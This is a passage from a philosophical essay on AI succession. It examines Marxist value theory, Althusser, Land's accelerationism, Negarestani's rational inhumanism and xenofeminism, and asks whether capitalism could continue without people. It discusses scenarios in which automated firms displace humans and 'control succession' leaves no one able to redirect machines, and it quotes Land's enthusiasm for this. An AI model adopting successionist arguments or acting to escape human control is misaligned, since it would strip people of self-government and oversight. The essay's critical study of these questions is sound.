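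His modest version also lets opponents of succession say what harm people suffer in case C, when firms no longer need them and they lose their livelihoods, which Althusser's position did not allow. They can say this without supposing that humanity has a destiny. But the modest version gives no reason to prefer humans to conscious machines with needs of their own, and a list of human needs cannot show that the society in case D is worthless.

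### Thompson: who is going to resist?

The historian E. P. Thompson, who had left the Communist Party in 1956, was much angrier. In *The Poverty of Theory* (1978), he accused Althusser of turning Stalinism into a philosophy. Thompson's own history of the English working class described how weavers and artisans made themselves into a class by the way they understood and fought their circumstances. He argued that Althusser's theory excluded this experience of reflecting on what is happening and acting on it. If people are only bearers of social relations, it makes no sense to appeal to them, and politics is left to those who have the correct theory.

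Sève had raised a related difficulty from inside the French party. He thought a contradiction in society leads to revolution through its effect on the people who live with it, so a theory that leaves them out cannot explain why they revolt.

Althusser answered that social relations create resistance as well as obedience. Factory owners brought workers together and drilled them, and the workers turned the discipline against their employers. Perry Anderson, in *Arguments within English Marxism* (1980), added that Thompson had failed to distinguish several kinds of agency. People have always pursued private aims, and often public ones such as winning a war, but deliberate collective attempts to remake society are rare and recent. How much agency people have is therefore a historical question that no theory of human nature can settle in advance.

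These replies show that an antihumanist can explain why people resist, but they don't show why anyone should. A political movement needs both, and the lack of a reason to resist would matter in a conflict over AI. Factory workers had power because their employers needed them. If machines do the work, this mechanism, which Althusser relied on, stops operating. Opponents of a takeover would have to organise as citizens or neighbours, and they would have much more need of the shared reasons that he left to ideology.

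Anderson's point also fits Mason's comparison with the market. If people have rarely steered their societies, control succession would mainly take away their chance to do so in the future.

### Weatherby and the human remainder

In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature and digital theory, brings a related antihumanism to AI. He attacks what he calls "remainder humanism", which he described in an interview with Robin Manley as the claim that machines can do something but humans do it better or more truly. Each time the machines improve, the defenders of humanity fall back on whatever distinction is left.

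Weatherby's example is language. The linguist Emily Bender locates the essence of language in the speaker's intention, and Noam Chomsky locates it in cognition, so both can deny that a language model really has language. Weatherby prefers the structuralist view of Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to all the other words. A language model compresses an enormous amount of text into a mathematical record of such relations, and Weatherby considers its output real language. Carrigan's *The most important book about LLMs that currently exists* quotes Henry Farrell's summary that language can exist "as a system independent of the humans who employ it".

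Weatherby's approach closely resembles Althusser's, since both explain a system by its internal relations and do not begin with a human subject. Weatherby also limits his claim. He told Manley that capturing language does not amount to capturing intelligence or the "species being" of humans, and that dropping remainder humanism "does not mean saying humans and machines are the same".

He has little to say about succession itself. He accuses both enthusiasts and doomsayers of remainder humanism, because they assume that machines will surpass people at everything and then ask what will be left for us. He dismisses superintelligence as "an event that is not occurring", but AI has advanced so much since the book came out that this claim is no longer a safe reason to ignore the question. Even an entirely correct theory of how language works need not settle who should govern or whether humanity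 should survive.

His criticism applies to some of the arguments against succession. Mason's list of uniquely human abilities and Sidorkin's human core are both pure remainder humanism. The criticism does not apply to the view that people should govern themselves even if machines would do it better, because that view does not depend on humans outperforming machines.

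## Whether capitalism could continue without people

Althusser's theory allows a machine to hold an economic position, but it does not settle whether an economy would still be capitalist if machines held all of them. Marx describes capital as growing without regard to anybody's needs, which might suggest that it could continue after people had gone, but he also thinks only living workers can make it grow.

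### Money that turns into more money

In *Capital*, Marx compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. This exchange goes from commodity to money to commodity, or C–M–C, and it ends once the farmer's need for clothes is met. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This exchange runs M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, and Marx calls the increase, ΔM, surplus value. The merchant starts and finishes with money, so the exchange is pointless unless the sum grows, and the reason for increasing the £100 applies equally to the £110. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits".

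In this circuit, value changes from money into goods and back. Marx calls value an *automatisches Subjekt* in German, or "automatic subject", which the older English translation renders as "an automatically active character". The capitalist, whom Marx calls "capital personified", supplies the consciousness in this process.

Here Marx is partly mocking the way things look in the market, where value seems to have an "occult quality" of adding to itself and "lays golden eggs". Taken alone, the passage seems to describe something that could one day do without its human representatives, but in the chapters that follow he traces the added value to people's work.

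Marx's argument depends on a difference between machines and labour-power, the capacity to work that an employee sells by the day or the week. He reasons that if a machine costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days, £1 of its value passes into each day's product. However useful the machine is, it cannot pass on more than its own value. Wind and water also help production, but no labour went into them, so they pass on no value. A spinner, by contrast, might add enough value in six hours to cover a wage of three shillings. If she works for twelve, her employer keeps the value she adds in the other six.

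Marx calls money spent on machinery and materials constant capital, because its value passes into the product unchanged. He calls money spent on labour-power variable capital, because workers add more value than they are paid. In his vocabulary, machines are "dead" labour, the stored result of past work, and only "living" labour creates new value.

### A small example

In a made-up example, a firm uses up machinery and materials worth 80 and pays wages of 20. Its workers add 40, so the product is worth 120 and the firm keeps a surplus of 20.

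| Who does the work | Machinery | Wages | Surplus | Value of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Machines that only pass on their cost | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Machines that sell their labour-power | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

Suppose machines replace the workers at no extra cost. If the machines add only their own cost to the product's value, the firm spends 80 and has a product worth 80, so there is no surplus, even though the factory may make as many shirts as before. But if the machines hire themselves out for 20, spend it on electricity and repairs, and add 40 in value, there is a surplus again with no people involved.

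Firms would automate their own surplus away because the first to do so makes more profit. It can go on selling at 120, since its rivals still employ people and their costs set the price, so it makes 40 instead of 20. The others copy it or go bankrupt, and the price falls towards 80, which wipes out the ordinary profit along with the extra. The firms have each acted sensibly but together destroyed the source of surplus value. This is an extreme version of Marx's reason for expecting the rate of profit to fall as machinery replaces workers.

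Some Marxists conclude that capitalism cannot outlive human labour. According to Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024), Atle Mikkola Kjøsen argued in "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?" (2013) that even sophisticated robots are dead labour. A world in which self-replicating robots did all the work would then produce no surplus value and would not be capitalist. In *Marx After Marxism*, Nesbitt (2017) distinguishes the recurring struggle over wages and profits from a one-way "posthuman" process in which automation reduces living labour's capacity to produce surplus value. He expects this process to make more and more people superfluous and to undermine capital's ability to expand. On this view, capitalism might ruin many people but would break down before it could replace them all.

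### What would make a machine a worker

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff consider whether a machine could do what the last row of the table describes. They think much of the left has misjudged AI. Khreiche (2020) explains in *Book Review* that they criticise both writers who minimise AI by pointing to the hidden human labour behind it and left accelerationists who assume that a socialist movement could simply take the technology over. Their third chapter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and act across many domains.

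The argument begins with a disagreement about working animals. Adam Smith counted a farmer's labouring cattle among the productive labourers. Marx treated a working animal as the economic equivalent of a machine because, he thought, animals do not plan, imagine or reflect on what they make. *Humans, Robots and Values* (Renaud and Cockshott, 2016) revisits this disagreement to compare human work with that of robots. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, Non.copyriot's detailed summary of *Inhuman Power*, the book replies that animals think more like humans than Marx supposed. It adds that the program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, played moves that people would have called creative if a human had made them. On the capacity reading of species-being, a machine might therefore be able to do what Marx called labour.

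The book treats general ability as the test of labour. A person who drives a van can also cook and learn bookkeeping, but AlphaGo could only play Go, so the book does not conclude that it was working. It leaves open whether a machine would also need consciousness to perform labour.

In 2019 this made the question look remote, and Khreiche described AGI as largely fictional. General-purpose models now write software, translate and prove theorems, so by the book's own test they are much closer to labouring than any system available when it was written. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, still dismisses as propaganda the claim that "scaling", or training models with ever more data and computing power, might lead to AGI. That dismissal is harder to defend with each generation of models, though much of Lohmann's analysis of living and dead labour could stand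 without it.

A general ability to work is still not enough to create value. The worker must also be in a particular social position. Marx says that a capitalist has to find a worker who is "free in the double sense", free to sell his labour-power and free of anything else he could sell. According to Non.copyriot, an AGI would have to meet similar conditions:

- It is a legal person and sells its own labour-power. An AGI that a firm buys outright is just equipment.
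- It owns no means of production, so it cannot work for itself.
- It needs things such as electricity and computing power, and can get them only by buying them.
- It competes for work with people and with other AGIs, and has to keep its software up to date.

An AGI in this position would have changed from constant to variable capital. It would produce a surplus as long as its wage was less than the value it added. That surplus could be large, because Marx ties the price of labour-power to the cost of maintaining the worker, and running another copy of a program may cost very little.

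On this view, a machine could do identical work on Monday as company property and on Tuesday as a contractor, and create value only on Tuesday. Harry Cleaver's notes on Marx, in *Chapter 8*, suggest a way to make sense of this. Cleaver complains that words like "create" and "transfer" make value sound like a substance, when it is really a sociopolitical aspect of labour. If so, a change in legal status could alter it, much as a house starts to yield rent when a tenant replaces the owner, although the building is the same. But then the theory describes relations between the parties, and we can't use it to work out how much machines can produce or whether they can displace people.

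The conditions are also against the interests of the firms that own the machines. A company that frees its AGI must pay it a wage and may lose it to a competitor, while a company that keeps it pays only for its upkeep. Machines in a fully automated economy would therefore probably remain property, unless governments gave them legal standing or companies run by software began to hire other machines.

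If machines took all the positions, people would be unnecessary. Khreiche quotes the book's suggestion that AGI might leave humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". The metaphor fits Kjøsen's earlier *Human Material in the Communication of Capital* (2013), which reads Marx alongside the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who treated human beings as components of an information system. Kjøsen also raised the question of a "non-human" Marxist theory there. In this view, capitalism is like a program that needs something to fill the roles of worker, owner and buyer. Humans have filled these roles so far, but other things might fill them instead.

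It is a little unclear how likely the three writers think capitalism without humans is. The blurb of *Inhuman Power* flatly predicts that AI will make humanity obsolete, or turn it into a species of wage-earning transhumans, unless a communist revolution prevents it. Ross reads their "capitalism without humans" more as a correction to socialists who expect automation to bring everyone a life of leisure than as a forecast. Khreiche's summary supports Ross's reading, since it says AGI would make humanity outdated, but only if AGI is ever developed.

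### Is labour the only source of value?

These arguments depend on the labour theory of value, which most economists reject and Marxists debate among themselves. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the claim that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit, and adds that people who live off their assets have an interest in denying it. They do have that interest, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

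The economist Steve Keen finds it arbitrary to say that machines transfer value without creating any, according to Cosmonaut's *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022). A worker can add more value than the cost of keeping a worker, so a machine might also add more than the cost of building it. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes even Wright as conceding that one can measure an economy's costs in several ways, and talk equally of surplus oil, corn or energy value.

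Once nobody works, whether an economy produces a surplus depends on how the surplus is measured. Suppose 100 robots can keep themselves in repair and build ten more every year. They produce no surplus in human labour-time, but the number of robots grows by 10 per cent a year, and whoever owns them can sell the new ones or set them to work.

A Marxist can insist that the ten robots are a surplus product, not surplus value. That may be correct, but the robots will still take up land and use electricity. The labour theory of value helps to decide whether such an economy counts as capitalist, but it doesn't show that the economy would break down, so it doesn't rule out case C.

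### An economy without human customers

Another objection is that somebody has to buy what the machines make. Ross describes the ordinary version of the problem, in which employers want to keep wages low but also need people with enough money to buy their goods. With no people at all, bakeries and shoe factories would have to close.

But a lot of trade never involves a household. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx divides the economy into department I, which makes means of production, and department II, which makes consumer goods. In his numerical example, two-thirds of department I's output by value stays within department I, where it replaces used-up machines and materials. A mine buys steel, for instance, and a steelworks buys ore. Power stations, chip factories and robot builders could trade with one another in the same way. AGIs that earned wages would be customers too, since they would have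 to pay for electricity and repairs.

The lack of human buyers is therefore a bigger problem during the transition than in the final state. If people lost their wages before machines and firms had replaced them as customers, sales would collapse. The slump could stop automation for a while, or push governments into paying everyone an income. It could also bankrupt the firms that still depended on households and leave the market to those that did not.

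### Land's welcome

Nick Land is delighted by the same prospect. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that one idea had guided his work for twenty years, that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. His evidence is a likeness between free-market advocates' belief that order emerges without a planner and the work of complex-systems researchers, who have produced organised behaviour from nearly random circuits or from very simple robot parts joined together. Land also sees a parallel between current arguments about making AI secure and older arguments about controlling markets. He asked his audience whether anyone could still usefully separate the two subjects.

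The talk is short and contains no verdict on what should happen to humanity. Land's enthusiasm is clearer elsewhere. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any outside revolution could, and calls the left accelerationists' distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* traces his conception of capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity, and calls his attitude to its acceleration "ecstasy". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues see a capitalism without people as a reason for revolution, whereas Land thinks capital is already carrying out the only real revolution. Verdon's effective accelerationism draws partly on Land's ideas, and Negarestani's rational inhumanism is partly a reply to them.

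Markets and AI can be alike without being the same thing. Languages also develop without a planner, and they are not capitalism. States have paid for much AI research, and a socialist planning office could train a model of its own. Land might answer that no office could keep control of the model, but that would be a claim about powerful AI under any economic system. He also gives no reason to welcome capital's expansion. A process can expand forever without being good for anyone, and the capital he admires need not include any being that enjoys its success.

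Treating capital as an agent also makes it easy to overlook the people who own the data centres, order more chips and collect the dividends. Socialist Studies complains that futurologists take private ownership for granted and then debate what robots will do to us, when the political question is who owns and controls them. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified" but still has a person in mind, since he says in the same passage that the money starts from the capitalist's pocket and returns to it.

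The idea of an automatic subject is still useful because it explains why one kind-hearted owner cannot stop the process, though owners acting together, or a legislature, might be able to. "Capital needs fewer people" is best understood as shorthand for what firms must do to survive under a particular set of laws, which people can change. The phrase would describe a literal agent only if machines held the property themselves and could defend it.

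### Ross: absorbed instead of abandoned

Ross fears a capitalism that "swallows humanity whole", whereas *Inhuman Power* describes one that continues without people. Marx described an early stage of capitalism, the formal subsumption of labour under capital, in which employers took over existing crafts and mostly made people work longer. In the later stage, real subsumption, they redesigned the work around machines. Ross thinks life outside work is now going through a similar change. Companies first learned to profit from the way people already talked and amused themselves, and are now giving them new ways of doing both. The last step would be devices inside the body, or minds that exist as data.

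A digital person would be both a worker and a piece of capital, which would erase Marx's distinction between living and dead labour. Everything they did, even for fun, would produce something for a company to take. Marx thought freedom begins where necessary work ends, so someone whose every act produced value would never be free, however pleasant their life was.

Ross anticipates the complaint that this stretches the word "value" too far, and the complaint is fair. A company can make money from records of my footsteps without my having worked for it, just as weather forecasters make money from records of rain. Whether a digital person was company property would depend on who owned the hardware and what the law allowed. Ross partly admits this by saying that a transhuman condition would be "an entirely new question" if technology had first been separated from capital.

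Ross also raises an objection that would apply even under socialism. Following Nietzsche, Ross compares consciousness to a flea on a donkey's head that imagines it is steering. The donkey is the body and its drives. Engineers who copied the conscious mind would copy the flea and leave the donkey to die. If Ross is right, turning people into data would be another way for them to die out, and the company would own only something that resembled them.

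### Case C: the firms that win

In the worked example, case C starts when the first firm to automate makes an extra profit and the rest have to follow, which makes people redundant. Nobody has to be a successionist for this to happen. If directors are bearers of economic relations, as Althusser thought, the shareholders would replace any director who refused to automate.

Redundancy alone doesn't make people die out. Marx expected capitalism to produce a surplus population of the permanently unemployed, but the unemployed can live on public money, on their relatives or on land of their own. For their numbers to fall towards zero, automated firms would also have to outbid them for land, energy and food, and governments would have to use courts and police to protect the property of companies that no longer employed or fed anyone. Competition explains why firms automate but not why everyone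 else would accept this outcome, so case C is much less inevitable than it first appears.

Control succession begins when even the owners of the machines cannot change course, perhaps because software runs the companies, the companies own one another, and no government can shut them down. If a few hundred shareholders own all the machines and could still redirect them, the rest of humanity has lost power to other people. That is oligarchy, which socialists have always had reason to oppose. The start of control succession is easy to misjudge because it need not be visible. Owners who have obeyed the market for years may discover that they have lost control only when they first try to use it.

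What would remain after the last person died depends on whether the machines have experiences and whether they sell their labour-power, two questions that are easy to confuse.

If the machines have no experiences and belong to companies, robots build robots. On a strict reading of Marx, this is no longer capitalism because no surplus value exists, though the factories may be as busy as ever. It isn't experiential succession either. Successionists who want our successors to have better lives than ours should find this outcome as worthless as socialists do. Land has no obvious reason to object on his own premises, since he values the process and not anyone's experience of it.

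If the machines were conscious and worked for wages, then by the standard of *Inhuman Power*, capitalism would have survived humanity and acquired a new working class. Marxists who accept that machines could be species-beings would have to regard these workers as alienated and exploited, as human workers were. Anyone who hoped that machine succession would at least produce a better society would be disappointed, because the class division that humans created would continue without them.

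The machines might also be conscious and owned. They would sell nothing and earn nothing, so under the book's conditions they would create no value, and a Marxist could conclude that capitalism had ended. But these machines would be slaves and might be miserable, and the end of capitalism would not help them. We can't use a theory of value to decide whether a being's life matters.

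## Xenofeminism and rational inhumanism: the human as something to be revised

Nick Land and Reza Negarestani both use the word "inhuman" approvingly, but they no longer mean the same thing by it. Le (2019) explains in *Spirit in the Crypt* that Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under the influence of Land's nihilism, then abandoned that nihilism for a philosophy of reason. Negarestani now uses "inhuman" to mean people's power to correct their own idea of what they are. The xenofeminists also refuse to treat anything about people as fixed, starting with gender.

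Both positions might lead someone from revising the human to replacing it. Negarestani writes about artificial intelligence at length and says a machine could earn the title "human". The Xenofeminist Manifesto does not discuss machine successors, so its implications for them have to be inferred.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Negarestani published his essay in two parts in early 2014. He begins *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* by distinguishing sentience from sapience. Sentient creatures perceive their surroundings and respond to them, while sapient ones can also recognise a rule as a rule and ask whether it is a good one. A dog, for example, can learn to stay off the sofa, but it can't ask why it has to or object that the rule is unfair.

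Negarestani argues that sapience depends on the game of giving and asking for reasons, an idea he takes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. No outside authority oversees the game, so participants hold one another to what they have said. An engineer who calls a bridge safe must be ready to explain why, and to close it if a colleague finds a crack. Negarestani defines humans by their ability to take part in this game. Evolution may explain how they came to have that ability, but his definition depends on what a being can do, regardless of its ancestry or what it is made of.

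His argument for revision then goes roughly like this:

1. To be human is to be able to give and ask for reasons.
2. Anyone who makes a commitment also takes on whatever follows from it.
3. If the consequences clash with their other commitments, they have to give something up.
4. Being human, in this sense, is itself a commitment.
5. So people who take it seriously must keep working out what it involves, and revise their idea of the human as they go.

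Suppose a man in 1900 says that everyone who has to obey the law should have a vote, but thinks only men should vote. His wife points out that she has to obey the law too. He must change his mind about women or find a better principle. If he changes his mind about women, he also changes his idea of a citizen, though he never set out to.

Negarestani adds that this kind of reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before, as often happens with medical diagnoses. So nobody can say in advance what people will come to think a human is.

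In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, Negarestani (2014) argues that reason is autonomous, meaning that only reasons can show that a reason is bad. Reason has a history and depends on social practices, but neither biology nor custom can overrule it. He takes up Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand and says that revision washes away every portrait of humanity. It may eventually leave so few familiar features that people wonder whether to keep using the word "humanity".

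Negarestani also says that rational agency is not "necessarily biological". He thinks we can break reasoning down into simpler abilities, none of which is reasoning by itself, and rebuild it from them. If he is right, engineers could in principle make a machine that reasons. He welcomes this, and regards the automation of reasoning as part of reason's freedom to develop itself.

The step from the fourth claim to the fifth is the least secure. A commitment to reason obliges people to change a belief when they meet a good argument against it, but not to keep changing. Someone might examine her wish to live and die as an ordinary mortal, listen to every objection, and keep it. Negarestani describes ceasing to revise as a form of irrationalism, which is fair to people who refuse to listen but not to those who have listened and were not persuaded. His argument shows that the human is open to revision,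 but not that a reasonable person has to end up wanting to be a machine or wanting one as an heir.

His definition also seems to leave out newborns and people with advanced dementia, who cannot give reasons. Negarestani could reply that "human", as he uses it, is a status that carries responsibilities, and that beings without it can still be wronged. But then we cannot use his account of the human to decide whose suffering matters, and we need another principle to protect those who cannot argue for themselves.

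### Against humanism and antihumanism

In a later summary, *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, Negarestani (2022) calls essentialist humanism and antihumanism "two faces of the same coin". Essentialist humanists believe in a fixed human nature, given by God or biology, and want people to live up to it. Antihumanists, as he describes them, conclude from science and technology that this nature is nothing special, and want people to stop thinking so highly of themselves. Both move from a description of the human to a claim about what people ought to do. Neither admits that "ought" belongs to the game of reasons, which only creatures who can follow reasons can play. Even someone who tells people to let go of humanity is making a recommendation and has to give reasons for it.

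This objection works well against a successionist who reasons that humans are one arrangement of matter among many and should therefore step aside. It does not apply to Althusser, who denied that a human essence explains history but drew no conclusion from this about how to treat people.

Negarestani is equally impatient with what he calls "kitsch Marxism". He considers class struggle indispensable, but complains that many Marxists have a ready-made reply to any constructive proposal, such as asking who decides when someone appeals to the better reason, or who "us" is when someone says "us". He thinks they criticise existing norms without ever producing new ones. The complaint has some force, but a question asked out of habit can still deserve an answer, and "Who decides?" is a good question to put to a company building a superintelligence.

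### The charge against Land

Negarestani returned to his 2014 essay in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (TripleAmpersand, 2025), a polemic written to be read aloud. His main charge is that Land passes selection off as justification. As Negarestani presents Land's view, whatever wins deserves to win and anyone who objects is only showing symptoms of fear, so Land never has to answer an objection on its merits.

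One of Negarestani's several objections to this view is that a trait can be selected without being selected *for*. If the firms that survive a recession all have young directors, the market was not necessarily selecting for youth. Young directors may be common in industries that did well for other reasons. To show that a competition favours intelligence, Land would have to identify the mechanism and say what would have happened without it.

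People also partly shape the surroundings in which selection takes place. Negarestani draws here on Alexander Bogdanov, the early socialist whom Marxist transhumanists claim as an ancestor. Bogdanov treated selection as a general process that strengthens some connections and breaks others, depending on how people organise the setting. Negarestani adds that prices reflect power, scarcity and coercion as well as what people want, so a price is "a signal, not a reason". This bears on case C, where the firms that replace people win under particular property laws, and their success is not evidence that those laws are good.

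Land also argues that if everything we want leads through Pythia, his name for an oracle-like superintelligence, then what we really want is Pythia. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but that doesn't mean he wants oxygen rather than writing.

These arguments also count against Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon, who at best have only predicted a winner.

Negarestani's arguments do not refute Land's forecast, however. According to Negarestani, Le defends Land by saying that only time will tell, and that superior intelligences will correct human illusions better than human argument can. Negarestani replies that Le is making an argument while declaring argument obsolete. This is a good debating point, but a community that has lost a war can no longer press its case, however strong. Negarestani accepts that thinking cannot always control events, and he wants institutions that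 let people question decisions, reverse them and repair the damage.

He applies the same standard to AI. He writes that a system people can only admire, fear or obey "is not a partner in reason" but a sovereign. Case A would fail this test because nobody can overrule the machines, even though they govern well. A Marxist who believes in self-emancipation objects to case A because people did not create their good life themselves, while on Negarestani's premises the problem is that the machines are accountable to nobody.

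Negarestani's 2025 essay differs in emphasis from his 2014 one but doesn't retract it. In 2014 he wrote that humans have "no hold" over reason's programme of revision, and compared that programme to a catastrophe. In 2025 he warns that a creature able to revise itself can produce better errors as easily as better truths, so it needs institutions to test its conclusions. He also returns to the image of the face in the sand, but now points out that something new can be drawn there. In the shortened version, he says he has critical objections to "this piece" but doesn't say what they are.

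"A Darkness unto Itself", a later piece that TripleAmpersand has introduced on its website, offers a clearer second thought about AI itself. It replies to an essay called "The Superdark Factory" and is about what happens to agency when thinking is spread across organisations that move too fast for any individual to follow. It also returns to Negarestani's 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*, keeping the book's criterion for rational agency but no longer treating its account of how such agency develops as a likely path for today's AI. Systems can become much better at acting in the world without coming to hold commitments and revise them for reasons. If so, the machines most able to take over might not qualify as human in Negarestani's sense.

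### The Xenofeminist Manifesto

The collective Laboria Cuboniks also treats reason as a means of liberation in *Xenofeminism* (2015), usually known as the Xenofeminist Manifesto. It rejects the idea that reason is male by nature. It argues that men's dominance of science conflicts with science's own standards, since whether a proof is good does not depend on the sex of the person who found it. It holds that everyone has the right to speak "as no one in particular".

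Their best-known slogan is "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Behind it are two claims that sound contradictory:

- Ontological naturalism: nature is all there is, and there is nothing that people cannot study scientifically and alter with technology.
- Normative anti-naturalism: the fact that something is natural does not make it right.

Pregnancy illustrates how the two claims fit together. It has physical causes that doctors can investigate and sometimes change, which is the first claim. It can also injure or kill, and calling this natural gives nobody a reason to put up with it, which is the second. Neither claim establishes which changes would be good. The collective admits that facts and values are hard to separate, and calls untangling them an infinite task.

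Normative anti-naturalism rules out the successionist argument that replacing humanity is justified because it is the next stage of evolution, for the same reason that it rules out the conservative argument that keeping women at home is justified because it is natural.

Laboria Cuboniks claim in the manifesto that alienation is "the labour of freedom's construction" and that people need more of it. They use "alienation" to mean distance from whatever seems given, such as a body, a family role or an inherited identity. A trans woman has this distance when she refuses to accept that her body at birth settles who she is, and it gives her freedom to act.

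For Marx, alienation means that people's own activity and products confront them as a hostile power. Xenofeminists use the word for a kind of distance that they praise, and the two ideas don't conflict. A nurse who is free of traditional ideas about women has plenty of the xenofeminists' alienation, but she still has too little of Marx's freedom if she can't control her shifts. This distance is close to Marx's idea of species-being, since people could hardly make their life activity an object of will if they couldn't stand back from it.

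Like Marx, the collective opposes capitalism. They want an end to the "treadmill of capital" and to drudgery at work and at home. They describe electronics workers in monotonous, badly paid jobs, and Ghanaian villages that have become dumps for electronic waste. They write that technology "isn't inherently progressive" and should stop serving the exclusive interests of capital. They ask whether activists could combine 3D-printed medicines, telemedicine abortion clinics and online forums about hormone treatment into a system of free, open-source medicine. They are glad that the internet has weakened official gatekeepers' control over hormones, but say that handing this control to the market would not be a victory.

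Laboria Cuboniks say that they want a politics built from "the needs of every human" and that nothing is too sacred to re-engineer, including "gender and the human". Whether these two statements are compatible depends on what re-engineering the human involves, and the manifesto's treatment of gender gives the best clue. They call themselves gender abolitionists but say they do not want to eradicate the traits people now call masculine or feminine. They want a society in which those traits no longer determine who has power, and they hope that "a hundred sexes" will bloom. Abolishing "the human" in the same way would not require anyone to disappear, but would mean that being human no longer gave anyone the right to dominate other beings.

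### Hester and Heft

Helen Hester, a member of the collective, developed its ideas in *Xenofeminism* (2018). One of her main examples is the Del-Em, a simple suction kit that American feminists devised in the early 1970s so women could remove the contents of the womb at home, without a doctor. Users learned the technique from one another, and Hester values this amateur, shared control as much as the device.

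In *Xenofeminism*, Heft (2021) quotes Hester's call for "social reproduction against the reproduction of the social as it stands". Social reproduction is the feminist term for the work of raising children, caring for people and keeping a society going. Hester wants people to do this work in ways that don't recreate today's families and inequalities. She prefers Donna Haraway's word "kin" to "family" because it includes people with no blood tie. One might infer that a machine could someday count as kin too, joining a network of care that already includes people.

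Heft and Paddy Gordon, who both contributed to the 2021 special issue of *New Proposals*, are among those who see xenofeminism as a way to join Marxism to transhumanism. Heft takes from transhumanism the "Promethean" claim that there is no fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves, but drops its belief in a stable, rational self that directs the changes. He takes from Marx the observation that capitalism dissolves old social bonds and changes people along with their tools. He says xenofeminists want to use this dissolving force against gender.

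Heft then defends the collective against two critics. Jules Joanne Gleeson had objected that alienation is a feature of class domination, so it is strange to want more of it. Heft replies that xenofeminists oppose class domination and want estrangement from the idea of an authentic self. This is a fair reading of the manifesto, but Heft also denies that a "commodified existence" is intrinsically bad. The manifesto doesn't support that claim, and he doesn't need it, because a warehouse worker can object to how her employer treats her without believing in an authentic self. Lucca Fraser, another member of the collective, has conceded that the choice of the word "alienation" was "needlessly confusing".

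Annie Goh's criticism is harder to answer. She suspects that a "we" that speaks for everyone will turn out to be white and European. Heft answers that the "we" is deliberately broad, that it doesn't imply everyone's experience is the same, and that people can opt in. The manifesto itself warns against mistaking the male for the sexless and the white for the raceless. But an opt-in movement can still change the world for people who never joined it, which matters a great deal if the movement is to re-engineer the human species.

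Whether xenofeminism counts as a union of Marxism and transhumanism depends on how much of each it has to keep. It shares Marxists' aim of abolishing class and transhumanists' refusal to treat the body as fixed. It does not promise immortality or uploaded minds, and its technologies are mostly hormones, contraception, housing and software. James Steinhoff, who thinks Marxists should criticise nature as ruthlessly as they criticise capital, can accept it as a partial union. Jeff Noonan counts only a complete escape from finitude as transhumanism, which excludes most of xenofeminism.

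### Noys's criticism

Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term "accelerationism", thinks the movement's left-wing sympathizers never escaped its faults. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) argues that they reacted to the left's fear of technology with a love of it that was no more critical. In his view, both attitudes make technology a mythical force, so people stop asking who controls it and accept the pseudo-solution of merging with it. He notes that the accelerationists who still flourish are on the right, among them effective accelerationists who want to spread human consciousness, "or whatever replaces that consciousness", through the universe.

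Noys also discusses people on the fringe of accelerationism who have turned to reason and to Hegel. He names none of them, but the description fits Negarestani. Noys thinks they still owe too much to Nietzsche, because they make everything depend on choice and will.

Negarestani has a good answer to part of this, because he denies that a commitment is a "voluntaristic impulse". The man who favoured votes for everyone under the law did not choose to include his wife, since his principle required it. Noys could reply that people still have to choose reason first. But anyone who asks why they should be reasonable is asking for a reason, and so is already reasoning.

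Noys's point about control is stronger. Negarestani wrote at length in 2014 about how reason revises humanity, but very little about who would own the machines that reason. The xenofeminists do better, since they discuss factory workers, unequal access to medicines and the market's hold on invention. Yet they say they are not making a bid for revolution, and they prefer slow, deliberate construction to quick overthrow. Free software, their model, has given people excellent tools but not ownership of the data centres. If a few companies are close to building machines that could govern, this slow approach may leave those companies in charge.

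### From revising the human to replacing humans

A reader can easily confuse revising the human with replacing it. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, an introduction for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the book as being about reason transcending the "biological container" in which it was born, which suggests that the body can be discarded once reason has left it. Negarestani sometimes encourages this reading. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he calls artificial general intelligence "the extension of the human" and says that it marks humanity's maturity. He also wants to change or replace the structures that limit human experience, from the nervous system to language and culture, though this is not the same as replacing the person who has them.

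Negarestani would need at least two more premises to reach successionism. The first is that the machines in question really hold themselves to reasons, since outperforming people is not enough. In the 2025 essay he doubts that current models do this, because they project futures they "cannot want". The second is that what matters is the continuation of reasoning, not what reasoning beings owe one another.

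Some of his writing supports the second premise and some counts against it. In Part I of the 2014 essay he says that reason's main objective is to maintain and enhance itself. If that were the highest good, people would be useful only until something reasoned better. Elsewhere he treats rational agency as a source of obligations. Anyone who encounters another rational agent must recognise it as one and must not dominate or enslave it. People are already rational agents, so a machine that became one would owe them the same. The second view fits his attack on Land much better, because a machine that eliminated people would not have answered their objections.

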